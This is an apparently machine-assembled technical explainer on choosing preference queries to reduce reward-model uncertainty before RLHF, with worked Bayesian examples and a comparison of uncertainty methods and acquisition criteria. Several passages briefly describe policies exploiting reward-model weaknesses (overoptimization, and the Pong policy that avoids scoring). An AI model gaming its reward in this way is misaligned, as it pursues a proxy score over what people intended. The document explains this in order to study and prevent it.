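# Reducing uncertainty about the reward with chosen preference queries before reinforcement learning from human feedback

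## What a reward model learns from comparisons, and what stays uncertain

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training an AI system towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily write down. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function that scores every behaviour, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In RLHF, a program learns the reward function from people's judgments instead. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method's modern form to two groups that independently proposed in 2011 to infer the goal from choices between behaviours. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), it is now one of several training stages that follow a language model's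 initial training on large amounts of text.

Human judgments take time and money to collect, and any finite number of them is consistent with many candidate rewards. One proposal is to keep an explicit belief about the reward, update it after each answer, and then ask the question expected to be most informative. Training of the system itself begins only once little uncertainty about the reward remains. This approach might make data collection cheaper and produce a system that does more of what people intended, but evidence for one benefit is not necessarily evidence for the other.

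### From comparisons to a policy

RLHF for a language model usually starts from a model that already follows instructions. Annotators see a prompt with two outputs and choose the better one. Each such pair is called a query, or comparison. Engineers then fit a reward model, a function r(x, y) that scores an output y to a prompt x, so that its scores agree with the annotators' choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy, the rule by which the system produces outputs, so that its outputs score higher. According to Lambert, InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the policy.

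That last step maximises the following quantity over possible policies π:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average runs over prompts and the outputs that π produces for them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) term is zero when π matches the starting model π_ref and grows as π becomes more different from it, and β sets how strongly that difference is penalized. The penalty exists because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, the policy may move far from the starting model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

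Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of preferred outputs relative to rejected ones. Liu and colleagues derive it from the same penalised objective, replacing the reward with β times the logarithm of the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

### What one answer can reveal

To learn a reward from choices, one needs an assumption about how choices depend on reward. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

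P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The difference r(a) − r(b) is the reward margin. At a margin of 2, the annotator picks the better output with probability 0.88 and the worse one about one time in eight. Fitting the reward model means searching for the scores that make the annotators' answers most probable.

The formula depends only on the margin between the two scores. Adding 100 to every score changes no predicted choice, so no number of comparisons can reveal a constant added to the scores. Since both outputs in a query answer the same prompt, this constant could even differ between prompts. A constant that depends only on the prompt adds the same amount to the objective for every policy, so it doesn't change which policy is best. However, raw scores from two reward models can't be compared directly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for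 Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy's average score was zero.

Comparisons are also limited in how much information they provide. A yes-or-no answer has an entropy (the standard measure of uncertainty, in bits) of at most one bit, and it reaches one bit only when both answers are equally likely beforehand. An answer can therefore remove at most one bit of uncertainty about the reward on average, and most remove much less. Gao and colleagues found that reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, regardless of model size. Two thousand answers contain at most 250 bytes of information. Since each answer provides so little, it seems reasonable to choose queries carefully.

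### Uncertainty that answers reduce, and uncertainty that they do not

Suppose annotators have compared thousands of cooking recipes but no legal advice. The reward model will still score legal advice, but many different ways of scoring it would fit the data equally well. This uncertainty is called epistemic because it comes from a lack of data, and comparisons of legal advice would reduce it.

Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the answers themselves. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, assumed that annotators answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the better option is. Under that assumption, the probability of a correct answer never exceeds 0.95, even for someone who knows the reward perfectly, and more data cannot raise it.

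*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework from ETH Zurich for comparing methods of measuring reward uncertainty, writes the split as an equation:

H(Y) = I(Y; θ) + average of H(Y | θ)

Here Y is the answer to a query and θ is the set of reward model parameters. H(Y) is the total entropy of the answer before anyone gives it. The last term is the entropy that would remain if θ were known, which is the aleatoric part. The difference, I(Y; θ), is the epistemic part, which is how much we expect to learn about the reward from the answer.

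Two pairs of outputs show why the split matters. The outputs in the first pair are known to be equally good, while the margin for the second pair is equally likely to be +2 or −2. The predicted answer is fifty-fifty in both cases, with a total entropy of one bit. An answer about the first pair gives no information about the reward, because the annotator is choosing at random. For the second pair, the aleatoric part is 0.53 bits, and the answer gives the remaining 0.47 bits as information about the reward. An acquisition function, the score an algorithm uses to rank possible queries, will therefore waste labels if it measures only the total uncertainty in the predicted answer.

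The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends partly on the statistical model. *RewardUQ* makes the common assumption that each output has a fixed reward and all randomness is in the annotator's answer. Other researchers let the reward itself vary, and *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty in language models, treats the spread of such a reward as a measure of ambiguity in the human data. Disagreement between annotators looks like noise when their answers are pooled, but some of it can be learned if the data record who gave each answer. Liu and colleagues describe models that give each annotator a reliability parameter, and others that give each person or group a separate reward. They say the harder question is whether to estimate an average reward, a subgroup's reward or an individual's.

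Neither kind of uncertainty accounts for a mistake that annotators share. If they all favour confident prose over correct prose, collecting more of their comparisons will reduce the uncertainty, but the learned reward will still be wrong.

### Asking first, or asking throughout

The proposal puts the queries before policy training. Christiano and colleagues instead interleaved the two in the experiments that brought the method to deep neural networks. They trained a policy on simulated robot tasks and Atari games while annotators compared short clips of its latest behaviour, and the reward model was updated as the answers came in. They also tested a version that gathered all its queries at the start, and it did poorly. In Pong, the resulting policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. They concluded that feedback generally needs to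 be intertwined with training.

This problem for the proposal is real but narrower than it first appears. The early clips came from an untrained policy, so they showed little of what a competent player would do. Asking first failed because of poor coverage, meaning that the compared outputs included too few of the kinds of output that the trained policy would produce. It might still work when the compared outputs are more representative. A language model starts out competent and the penalty keeps it near its starting point, which should help.

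The choice of outputs to compare still affects where a reward model is accurate. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on the same prompts but with different pairs of outputs. One model, trained only on outputs from a public dataset, correctly ranked 76% of the dataset's pairs but only 59% of pairs from the policy about to be trained. Another, trained only on the policy's own outputs, correctly ranked 63% of the dataset's pairs and 66% of the policy's. They found that reward models that were accurate on the dataset but weak on the policy's outputs worked poorly for training the policy.

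Many developers now train in rounds. When a round collects fresh comparisons from the latest policy, the approach falls between collecting all comparisons before reinforcement learning and collecting them throughout it.

### Saving labels and improving the policy

Two claims about chosen queries are easy to confuse. The label-saving claim is that they produce an equally good reward model from fewer answers than the random baseline, which draws pairs for labelling at random. The alignment claim is that a policy trained after such queries comes closer to the intended reward, the function that scores outputs the way the people being served would want. The label-saving claim is much easier to test. Kaufmann and colleagues list the ability to evaluate a separate reward model in isolation among its benefits. One can hold back some comparisons and count how many the model ranks correctly, without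 training a policy.

That count can be a poor predictor of how the policy turns out. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four small language models against each of 13 reward models. Within each language model, they correlated the reward models' ranking accuracy with the policy's gain in a reward that stood in for the intended one. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. They also proved, for a simplified policy, that wrong scores for outputs the policy almost never produces have a negligible effect on training. An algorithm can use its query budget to reduce uncertainty about such outputs and barely change the trained policy.

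Razin and colleagues built a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but gave the outputs nearly equal scores. The policy improved more slowly under it than under far less accurate reward models, because policy training relies on score differences among the outputs the policy currently produces. Correct margins do not guarantee faster improvement either. When they trained a policy directly on the intended reward, which has the right margins and leaves no uncertainty to remove, it did worse for the first couple of passes through the data than a policy trained on a learned reward model. That advantage disappeared with longer training, as the intended reward levelled off sooner under the learned reward model and could fall, so accuracy still protects against exploitation.

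Some tests of a reward model may well be informative about the policy, though plain ranking accuracy, the one most people use, is a weak one. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which calls the mismatch between accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap", reports that its own benchmark tracks policy quality considerably better than others do. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out reasons before giving a verdict. The accuracy of the verdict alone predicted policy performance weakly, while a score that also took the reasons into account had a correlation of 0.947 with policy performance on one benchmark.

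None of this refutes the alignment claim, because Razin, Shang and their colleagues did not compare queries chosen to be informative with random ones. But their results do mean that showing a method needs fewer labels is no substitute for measuring the trained policy.

### Scoring a policy on a hidden reward

RLHF is used because nobody can write down the intended reward, so to measure that policy, experimenters choose a known reward function and hide it from the learning algorithm. A simulated annotator, a program that stands in for people, answers queries using the hidden function, and the algorithm sees only the answers. After training, the experimenters score the final policy on the hidden function. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best available policy's score.

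In a simulated robot task, the hidden function can be the task's built-in score, such as one for running forward. Christiano and colleagues used a program that always chose the clip with the higher score. Language tasks have no such score, so Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, fitted to real human choices, as a "gold" standard. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. Unlike a test on the reward model alone, this setup can reveal overoptimization, in which the score from the learned reward model keeps rising while the hidden reward falls.

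When a stand-in for human judgment answers the queries, "aligned" means aligned with the stand-in. A gold reward model has blind spots, and a policy that shares them can still score well. Built-in scores are no more reliable as a guide to what people want. On one robot task, Christiano and colleagues got better results from human answers than from answers based on the built-in score, apparently because they had asked people to favour clips in which the robot stood upright.

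The simulated annotators in both Christiano and Gao always picked the output with the higher hidden reward, however small the margin. A person choosing between two nearly equal outputs would answer almost at random. A query-selection algorithm that favors close comparisons may therefore look better in such a simulation than it would with people. How much better depends on how much noise the experimenters add to the simulated answers.

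## How each answer updates the belief about the reward

Ordinary training of a reward model yields one score for each output but does not show which other scores would have fitted the answers equally well. An algorithm that chooses queries by what it would learn from them needs to track these alternatives, using a set of candidate rewards, a probability for each, and a rule for revising the probabilities after every answer.

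The rule is Bayes' rule. Multiply the belief in each candidate reward r by the probability that r gave to the answer, then rescale the results so that they add up to one:

new belief in r = old belief in r × P(answer | r) / (sum of the same product over all candidates)

The Bradley–Terry model gives P(answer | r). The posterior is the new belief, and it serves as the prior for the next answer. If the answers are independent given the reward, their order doesn't affect the final belief, and updating after each answer gives the same result as updating on all of them at once. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which presents a method for matching users with language models, applies this update rule to a finite list of objectives that a user might have.

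### Three hypotheses and one answer

Suppose the developers of a chatbot consider three hypotheses: users want accuracy, users want brevity, or users want both equally. Each starts with a probability of 1/3. A query pairs a long, accurate output with a short, less accurate one. The reward margin is +2 if users want accuracy, −2 if they want brevity and 0 if they want both. The annotator prefers the long output.

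| Users want | Belief before | Margin | P(first preferred) | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.33 | +2 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| Brevity | 0.33 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Both | 0.33 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The products add up to 0.5, so rescaling doubles each of them. The entropy of the belief falls from 1.58 to 1.27 bits. Accuracy is now about seven times as probable as brevity, but the probability of "both" is unchanged. A hypothesis becomes more probable only if it gave the answer a higher probability than the candidates did on average, and "both" gave it exactly the average, 0.5.

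Now a second annotator sees the same pair. If this annotator also prefers the long output, the beliefs become 0.75, 0.01 and 0.24, and the entropy falls further, to 0.89 bits. If the second annotator prefers the short output, accuracy and brevity are equal again at 0.23 each, "both" rises to 0.54, and the entropy rises to 1.45 bits. A single answer can therefore make the belief less certain, but the average entropy over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, cannot rise. Many algorithms pick queries using the expected information gain, which is the amount by which this average falls.

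Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the candidates on the list. If users mostly want outputs that cite their sources, no answer can reveal it here because none of the three hypotheses includes that preference. The belief will settle on whichever hypothesis predicts the answers best, and its entropy will approach zero even though that hypothesis is wrong. The update also assumes Bradley–Terry noise, so if annotators are more erratic than the formula implies, each answer moves the belief too far.

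### A Gaussian belief over weights

Nobody can list every reward that users might have. The usual next step is to give the reward a formula with adjustable weights and to spread the belief over the weights. Liu and colleagues describe the linear version:

r(x, y) = θᵀφ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of numbers, or features, that describes the output and its prompt, and θ holds one weight for each feature. For a language model, the features are typically the network's internal representation of the text, which has 4,096 numbers in LLaMA 7B and 12,288 in GPT-3. The margin between two outputs is θᵀz, where z is the difference between their features. A feature with the same value for both outputs cancels out, so the answer gives no information about its weight.

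We assume the starting belief about θ is Gaussian, a bell curve extended to many dimensions. Its mean is the best guess of θ, and its covariance matrix contains the variance of each weight and the covariance of each pair. The inverse of the covariance matrix is the precision matrix, which grows as uncertainty shrinks.

One answer multiplies this bell curve by the S-shaped Bradley–Terry curve, and the result is no longer a bell curve. Exact updating is intractable, as Wang, Wang and Powell (2015), in *The Knowledge Gradient with Logistic Belief Models for Binary Classification*, explain. They use the Laplace approximation instead. It finds the peak of the posterior, measures how sharply the logarithm of the posterior curves there, and substitutes the Gaussian with the same peak and the same curvature. For a comparison, the curvature gives a simple update:

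new precision = old precision + p(1 − p) zzᵀ

In this formula, p is the predicted probability that the first output wins, and zzᵀ is the matrix of pairwise products of the entries of z. The added term is also the Fisher information of the answer, which measures how precisely the answer determines the weights near their current estimate.

The factor p(1 − p) is largest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5 and the model considers both answers equally likely. It drops to about 0.1 when p is 0.88 and to 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a comparison adds little when the model can already predict the answer with confidence. The other factor depends on how much the outputs differ. At the same p, doubling z quadruples the added precision.

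Suppose a single weight has a prior mean of 0 and a prior variance of 1, and a pair has z = 2. Before the answer, p is 0.5. The answer adds 0.25 × 4 = 1 to the prior precision of 1, so the precision rises to 2 and the variance falls to 0.5.

That figure is slightly too optimistic. Wang and colleagues evaluate p at the new peak, after the answer has moved the estimate. If the annotator prefers the first output, p there is 0.74 and the variance is 0.56. Numerical integration of the exact posterior gives 0.63, so even the proper Laplace approximation overstates how much this answer reduces the uncertainty. *On Preference Learning Based on Sequential Bayesian Optimization with Pairwise Comparison* (2021) instead uses moment matching, which picks the Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the updated belief. In this example it would give 0.63.

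When the reward has two weights, an answer can reduce uncertainty about one combination of them and leave another unchanged. Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, and each weight has a prior variance of 1. The three hypotheses above correspond to the weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the pair of outputs has z = (2, −2). After one answer, with p taken as 0.5, the variance of the difference between the weights falls from 2 to 0.67, while the variance of their sum stays at 2. The developers have learned something about how users trade accuracy against brevity, but nothing about how much users value the two together. To learn that, they need a pair in which one output is both more accurate and shorter.

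Wang and colleagues apply the update recursively. Each approximate posterior becomes the prior for the next answer, so the algorithm need not store earlier answers or refit to them. To save computation, they also keep only the diagonal of the precision matrix, one number per weight, which discards the correlations. In the two-weight example, this would give a variance of 1 for the sum, half the correct value, and an algorithm that relied on it would overestimate how much the annotator's answers had revealed about the sum.

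The Laplace approximation is well justified for linear rewards. *Personalized and situation-aware multimodal route recommendations* (2016), which learned travellers' preferences from pairs of routes, points out that a Gaussian prior combined with Bradley–Terry answers always gives a posterior with a single peak. If the posterior had several peaks, a Gaussian centred on one of them could miss most of the probability. The posterior also has thin tails, as a Gaussian does.

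### Approximations for neural reward models

Modern reward models are neural networks that learn their features as well as the weights on them. The posterior over their parameters can have many peaks, and its covariance matrix is too large to handle, with about 5 quadrillion entries for a network of 70 million parameters. Engineers therefore restrict the belief to a small part of the network or replace the formula with a collection of sampled models.

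The simplest way to restrict the Laplace approximation is to apply it only to the final layer and treat everything below as fixed. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) did this with a reward model built on Pythia-70M, a small language model. The final layer has about 512 parameters, so the matrix needed for the approximation has about 260,000 entries, few enough to compute exactly. The approximation is computed after ordinary training, which doesn't have to change.

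The factors p(1 − p) depend on the current estimate, so each new answer that changes the estimate also changes the contribution of every earlier answer, and an exact calculation has to go through all the data again. *RewardUQ* follows an earlier method that drops these factors and adds zzᵀ for each answer. Each update then takes little computation, but an answer the model could predict with 99% confidence gets as much weight as one it gave even odds, if the two pairs of outputs differ equally.

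A more serious weakness is that this belief covers only the last layer's weights. If the features do not distinguish a correct proof from a confident but wrong one, no setting of those weights can give them different rewards, and the calculated uncertainty will not show this problem.

**Low-rank adapters.** A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a small trainable correction to a large frozen weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. A rank-16 adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 131,072 parameters, under 1% of the original. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies a Laplace approximation to the adapter weights, so the belief also covers the layers that compute the features.

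Even the adapters have too many parameters for a full covariance matrix, so the method stores the curvature in a compressed, factorised form. It also treats the network's output as a linear function of the adapter weights near their fitted values. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark for methods of this kind, describes both approximations. The uncertainty therefore covers only small changes to the trained reward model, and excludes very different reward models that fit the answers equally well.

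**Ensembles.** An ensemble estimates uncertainty without computing curvature. Engineers train several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, then use the average of their scores as the estimate and the standard deviation as the uncertainty. Each member represents one plausible reward. Every additional full network requires more compute, and Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) note in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that practical ensembles often stop at ten or fewer members. Small heads on one shared network need far less compute. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) use an ensemble of shallow heads on a frozen language model and update the heads after each batch of comparisons.

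Ensemble heads that train on the same data tend to converge, so *RewardUQ* penalises each head for moving far from its random starting weights. It also penalises scores that drift from zero. Without this penalty, the heads' scores could differ by a constant that no comparison can reveal, and the difference would appear as uncertainty about each output.

Disagreement also misses any error that the members share. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) argues that ensembles whose members differ only in their final training capture uncertainty from the limited number of comparisons, but not from the representations that all members take from the same pretrained model. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that averaging more reward models removes unbiased errors, but not a flawed preference that the models "herd" towards. When the members agree on a wrong score, an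 algorithm that selects queries by disagreement therefore has no basis for selecting a query about it.

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units. Engineers normally use it only during training, but if they leave it on afterwards and score the same output several times, the scores vary, and their spread serves as an uncertainty estimate. This requires only one trained model. However, Osband and colleagues cite work showing that dropout can approximate a Bayesian posterior very poorly, partly because the spread depends on a dropout rate that the engineer fixes in advance, so the spread may not shrink as answers accumulate.

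**Epistemic neural networks.** Osband and colleagues start from the idea that a useful belief should predict several answers together. In the three-hypothesis example, the belief initially gives a probability of 0.5 that an annotator will prefer the long output. After one annotator prefers it, the probability for the next annotator rises to 0.69. A model in which annotators choose at random would give 0.5 both times. Both models give the same probability for any single answer considered alone, so only their predictions for several answers together show which one can learn from the answers.

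An epistemic neural network makes such joint predictions by taking an extra input, the epistemic index. Each value of the index selects a different plausible function, and the variation across values represents the epistemic uncertainty. In Osband and colleagues' version, a small add-on network produces this variation. It sums a trainable part and a fixed random part, called the prior network. Where there are data, training adjusts the trainable part to compensate for the random part, so the predictions fit the data at every index value. Far from the data, training does not force this adjustment, so the random part makes the predictions differ across index values.

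This supplies prior knowledge, which a plain ensemble lacks. *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, a Stanford lecture by Truong, lists that lack among the drawbacks of ensembles, along with the resources they require and their uncertain calibration. Osband and colleagues proved that, for linear regression with Gaussian noise, their construction approaches the exact Bayesian posterior as the number of index dimensions grows. There is no such guarantee for a language model trained on comparisons. On ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, the add-on gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks while using fewer parameters than two of those networks.

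Google DeepMind researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) trained an epistemic reward model on frozen features from Gemini Nano and updated it after every 32 answers. The model learned only from the latest 3,200 answers, whereas a true posterior would keep the information from every answer. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used a 9-billion-parameter model with 100 fixed prior networks and 100 trainable ones, which together added well under 5% to the parameter count. The large shared network learned only through the main reward estimate and stayed frozen while the 100 trainable networks learned from the same answers.

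The weak point is the random prior, whose design and scale reflect how uncertain the engineer thinks the model should be before it sees data. There is no obvious correct choice of either for a reward over text. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) found on a synthetic regression task that changing the type of prior network changed how well calibrated the uncertainty was.

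All these methods estimate uncertainty under an assumed model of the annotators. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the variance of the estimated reward grows when the statistical model allows annotators to differ, so treating them as alike can understate the uncertainty in the reward estimate.

### How the approximations compare

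Most studies apply one of these methods without comparing it with the others. *RewardUQ*, released in February 2026, compared four of them directly, none of which uses fixed random prior networks.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty estimate | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on a frozen language model | 32 billion parameters |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 low-rank adapters, each with its own linear head | 4 billion |
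| Dropout | 20 random dropout patterns in a model trained with DPO | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Laplace approximation on a single linear layer | 32 billion |

The researchers built every reward model on either Qwen 3 or Skywork-Reward-V2. Qwen 3 is a series of general language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a set of Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers used the adapter and dropout methods only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because these methods need more computation.

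They tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 62,000 training comparisons, and repeated the training on two other datasets of about 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The final tests used RewardBench, a public set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning.

Each method gave every output an interval around its estimated reward. The researchers counted a prediction as confident when the intervals of the two outputs did not overlap. Their ranking score rewards confidence in correct predictions and penalises confidence in wrong ones:

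score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

T and F are the numbers of pairs that the model ranks correctly and incorrectly, and CT and CF are the numbers of confident predictions in each group. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly. If it is confident about 60 of the correct pairs and 2 of the 20 incorrect ones, it scores 0.66. If it is confident about 40 of the correct pairs and 5 of the incorrect ones, it scores 0.34.

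However, a high score does not by itself show that the uncertainty estimates are useful. A model with the same accuracy but zero estimated uncertainty would count as confident on all 100 pairs and score 0.40, which is better than 0.34. The researchers partly guarded against this by first filtering out settings with poor calibration, meaning a large gap between the predicted probabilities and how often the predicted choice was right. They also set the interval widths by hand, using two standard deviations on either side for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but half a standard deviation for the Bayesian linear head. Some of the difference between methods may reflect those widths.

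The Bayesian linear head scored highest in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model and its size mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when they started from Skywork's reward models. From the general Qwen 3 models, they did worse than the adapter and dropout methods, which can adjust the features during training. Most earlier work had used general models, and the researchers conclude that it would probably have benefited from a better starting point.

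Larger models scored higher, but the gains shrank as models grew. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence. With increasing model size, confident mistakes fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose. Calibration was similar across methods in most settings. The clearest exception was the ensemble of heads on the general 32-billion-parameter model, where the errors in the ensemble's probability bounds rose sharply.

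The uncertainty estimates in *RewardUQ* were best with Skywork's models, which complicates the case for asking first. Those models had already been trained on 26 million comparisons before *RewardUQ* added its own, so much of their uncertainty about common preferences had probably gone. A developer starting on a new kind of task, with few relevant comparisons, may not have such a model.

The researchers left out policy training so that the quirks of reinforcement learning would not obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. They also didn't use the estimates to choose queries. They trained each reward model once, on a complete dataset of tens or hundreds of thousands of comparisons. A query-selection algorithm has to rely on its uncertainty estimates much earlier, after a few hundred or a few thousand answers, and the four methods could rank differently at that stage.

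## How the next comparison is chosen

Once an algorithm has a probability distribution over possible reward functions, it can estimate in advance how much an annotator's answer about a pair would reduce uncertainty about the reward. It scores every candidate pair and sends the highest-scoring one to an annotator. Researchers have proposed many such scores, and some of them rank the same pairs in opposite orders.

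### Expected information gain

Expected information gain, the average fall in the entropy of the belief, is slow to compute directly, because the algorithm has to update the belief separately for every candidate pair and every possible answer. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, rearranged the calculation so that it needs only the current belief:

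expected information gain = H(predicted answer) − average of H(answer | reward)

This score is the epistemic part of the uncertainty in the answer, which is the total minus the aleatoric part. For 20,000 candidate pairs, the direct method requires 40,000 trial updates, while the rearranged one requires none. Houlsby and colleagues named their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) because the score is highest when each plausible reward predicts an answer confidently but the predictions disagree.

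In the chatbot example with three hypotheses, both answers to the first query are equally likely, so the predicted answer has an entropy of 1 bit. The answer's entropy is 0.527 bits if users want accuracy or if they want brevity, and 1 bit if they want both. The average is 0.685 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.685 = 0.315 bits. This matches the fall from 1.58 to 1.27 bits that we calculated with Bayes' rule after the first answer.

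The table compares this query with three others under the same starting belief. Entropies are in bits, and the last column is the variance of the margin across the three hypotheses.

| Pair of outputs | Margin if users want accuracy, brevity, both | Entropy of predicted answer | Average entropy given the reward | Expected gain | Margin variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and accurate against short and less accurate | +2, −2, 0 | 1.000 | 0.685 | 0.315 | 2.67 |
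| Equally long and equally accurate | 0, 0, 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Equally long, one more accurate | +2, 0, +2 | 0.805 | 0.685 | 0.120 | 0.89 |
| One both shorter and more accurate | +2, +2, +4 | 0.421 | 0.395 | 0.026 | 0.89 |

The entropy of the predicted answer is a poor guide to which query to ask. The answer about the tied pair is as uncertain as the answer to the best query in the table, yet asking about the tied pair gains no information. Asking about a pair in which one output is both shorter and more accurate also gains little, because all three hypotheses predict the same winner and the answer is nearly certain.

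For a belief over continuous weights or a neural network, the algorithm estimates the gain by drawing reward functions from the belief and averaging over them. The members of an ensemble can serve as the draws. The estimate approaches the exact gain as the number of draws grows, but a few draws may agree on the answer by chance and make an informative query look worthless.

### Volume removal and disagreement

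Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback*, compared information gain with volume removal, then a leading criterion for robots that learn from comparisons. The products in Bayes' rule add up to less than one before rescaling, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removes. If p̄ is the predicted probability that the first output wins, averaged over the belief, the expected volume removed is:

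1 − p̄² − (1 − p̄)² = 2p̄(1 − p̄)

Volume removal aims to discard as much of the belief as possible with each answer. However, its formula depends only on p̄, so for pairs it ranks queries exactly as the entropy of the predicted answer does. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a query with two identical options is among the best possible queries by volume removal and among the worst by information gain. In their example, a passenger's preferred merging speed in a self-driving car is known to be between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Asking whether 24.9 or 25.1 is better would split the range in half, but no passenger could tell the two apart. Both criteria take about the same amount of computing, and information gain tends to produce questions that people find easier to answer.

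Volume removal has nevertheless worked in practice. Kaufmann and colleagues report one explanation, that the search for the best query usually gets stuck at a query that happens to be informative before it reaches the useless optimum. They also warn against scoring queries by the average entropy of ensemble members' answers, as some researchers do. That average measures only aleatoric uncertainty, so maximising it selects the pairs whose answers are most random.

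A more common choice for ensembles is disagreement, the variance of the members' predictions. The result depends on which prediction the engineer uses. Suppose two members put a margin at +0.1 and −0.1. If each member votes for a winner, they disagree completely, although the answer would provide only 0.002 bits. Variance in the margin is 0.89 in the table both for the equally long outputs and for the pair with an obvious winner, even though the first query is more than four times as informative. Variance in the predicted probability does better. Its values from the top row to the bottom are 0.097, 0, 0.032 and 0.002, which ranks the queries in the same order as the information gain.

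An ensemble that can be used to compute a variance can also be used to compute both terms of the information gain, so there is little reason to use the variance instead. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) estimated both terms from the same set of models. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested information gain, disagreement and answer entropy on simulated robot data, using five ways of representing the belief about the reward. Only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five.

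### Optimal design

The statistical theory of experimental design starts from Fisher information instead of samples. With a linear reward, each answer contributes p(1 − p)zzᵀ, where z is the difference between the outputs' features. A set of queries therefore has the information matrix

F = sum of p(1 − p)zzᵀ over the queries

and the inverse of F approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. There are several ways to summarise a covariance matrix in one number, and each gives a different criterion.

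| Criterion | What the algorithm optimises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | Largest determinant of F | Shrink the overall volume of uncertainty about the weights |
| A-optimal | Smallest trace of F⁻¹ | Reduce the average variance of the weights |
| G-optimal | Smallest maximum of zᵀF⁻¹z over chosen target pairs | Make the least certain prediction more certain |

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) recommend D-optimal design for language models because it avoids inverting F and does not require engineers to name the outputs whose rewards they want to predict. They apply it to the reward model's final layer and treat that layer's inputs as fixed features.

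The determinant of F is zero until the queries cover every direction, so the Bayesian version adds the precision of the prior. For a single query, the expected information gain is then approximately:

½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p)v)

Here v is the variance of the margin under the current belief. D-optimal design thus favors queries with high v, but gives them less weight when the model can already predict the answer. That is why the two queries in the table with equal margin variance get different scores.

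The approximation works best when the belief is already fairly narrow. With a prior variance of 1 for a single weight and z = 2, it gives 0.5 bits, while the exact expected gain is about 0.33 bits. At z = 4 it gives 1.16 bits, more than the 1 bit a yes-or-no answer can provide. Early in data collection, the score may still rank queries reasonably, but it is not a reliable measure of information gain in bits.

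*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the theory to comparisons judged by a language model instead of people. It gives the judge's bias its own parameters. If a judge favours long outputs, its answer to a pair that differs mainly in length could reflect either the human reward or the bias. The method subtracts the information that it cannot attribute to the human reward, so such a pair scores lower than it would under ordinary D-optimal design.

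### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling chooses outputs by drawing rewards at random from the belief. Double Thompson sampling, the variant that Dwaracherla and colleagues used with their epistemic reward model, draws one reward and takes the output that scores highest under it. It then draws a second reward and takes the output that scores highest under that one. The annotator compares the two outputs. If the same output scores highest under both rewards, the algorithm draws again.

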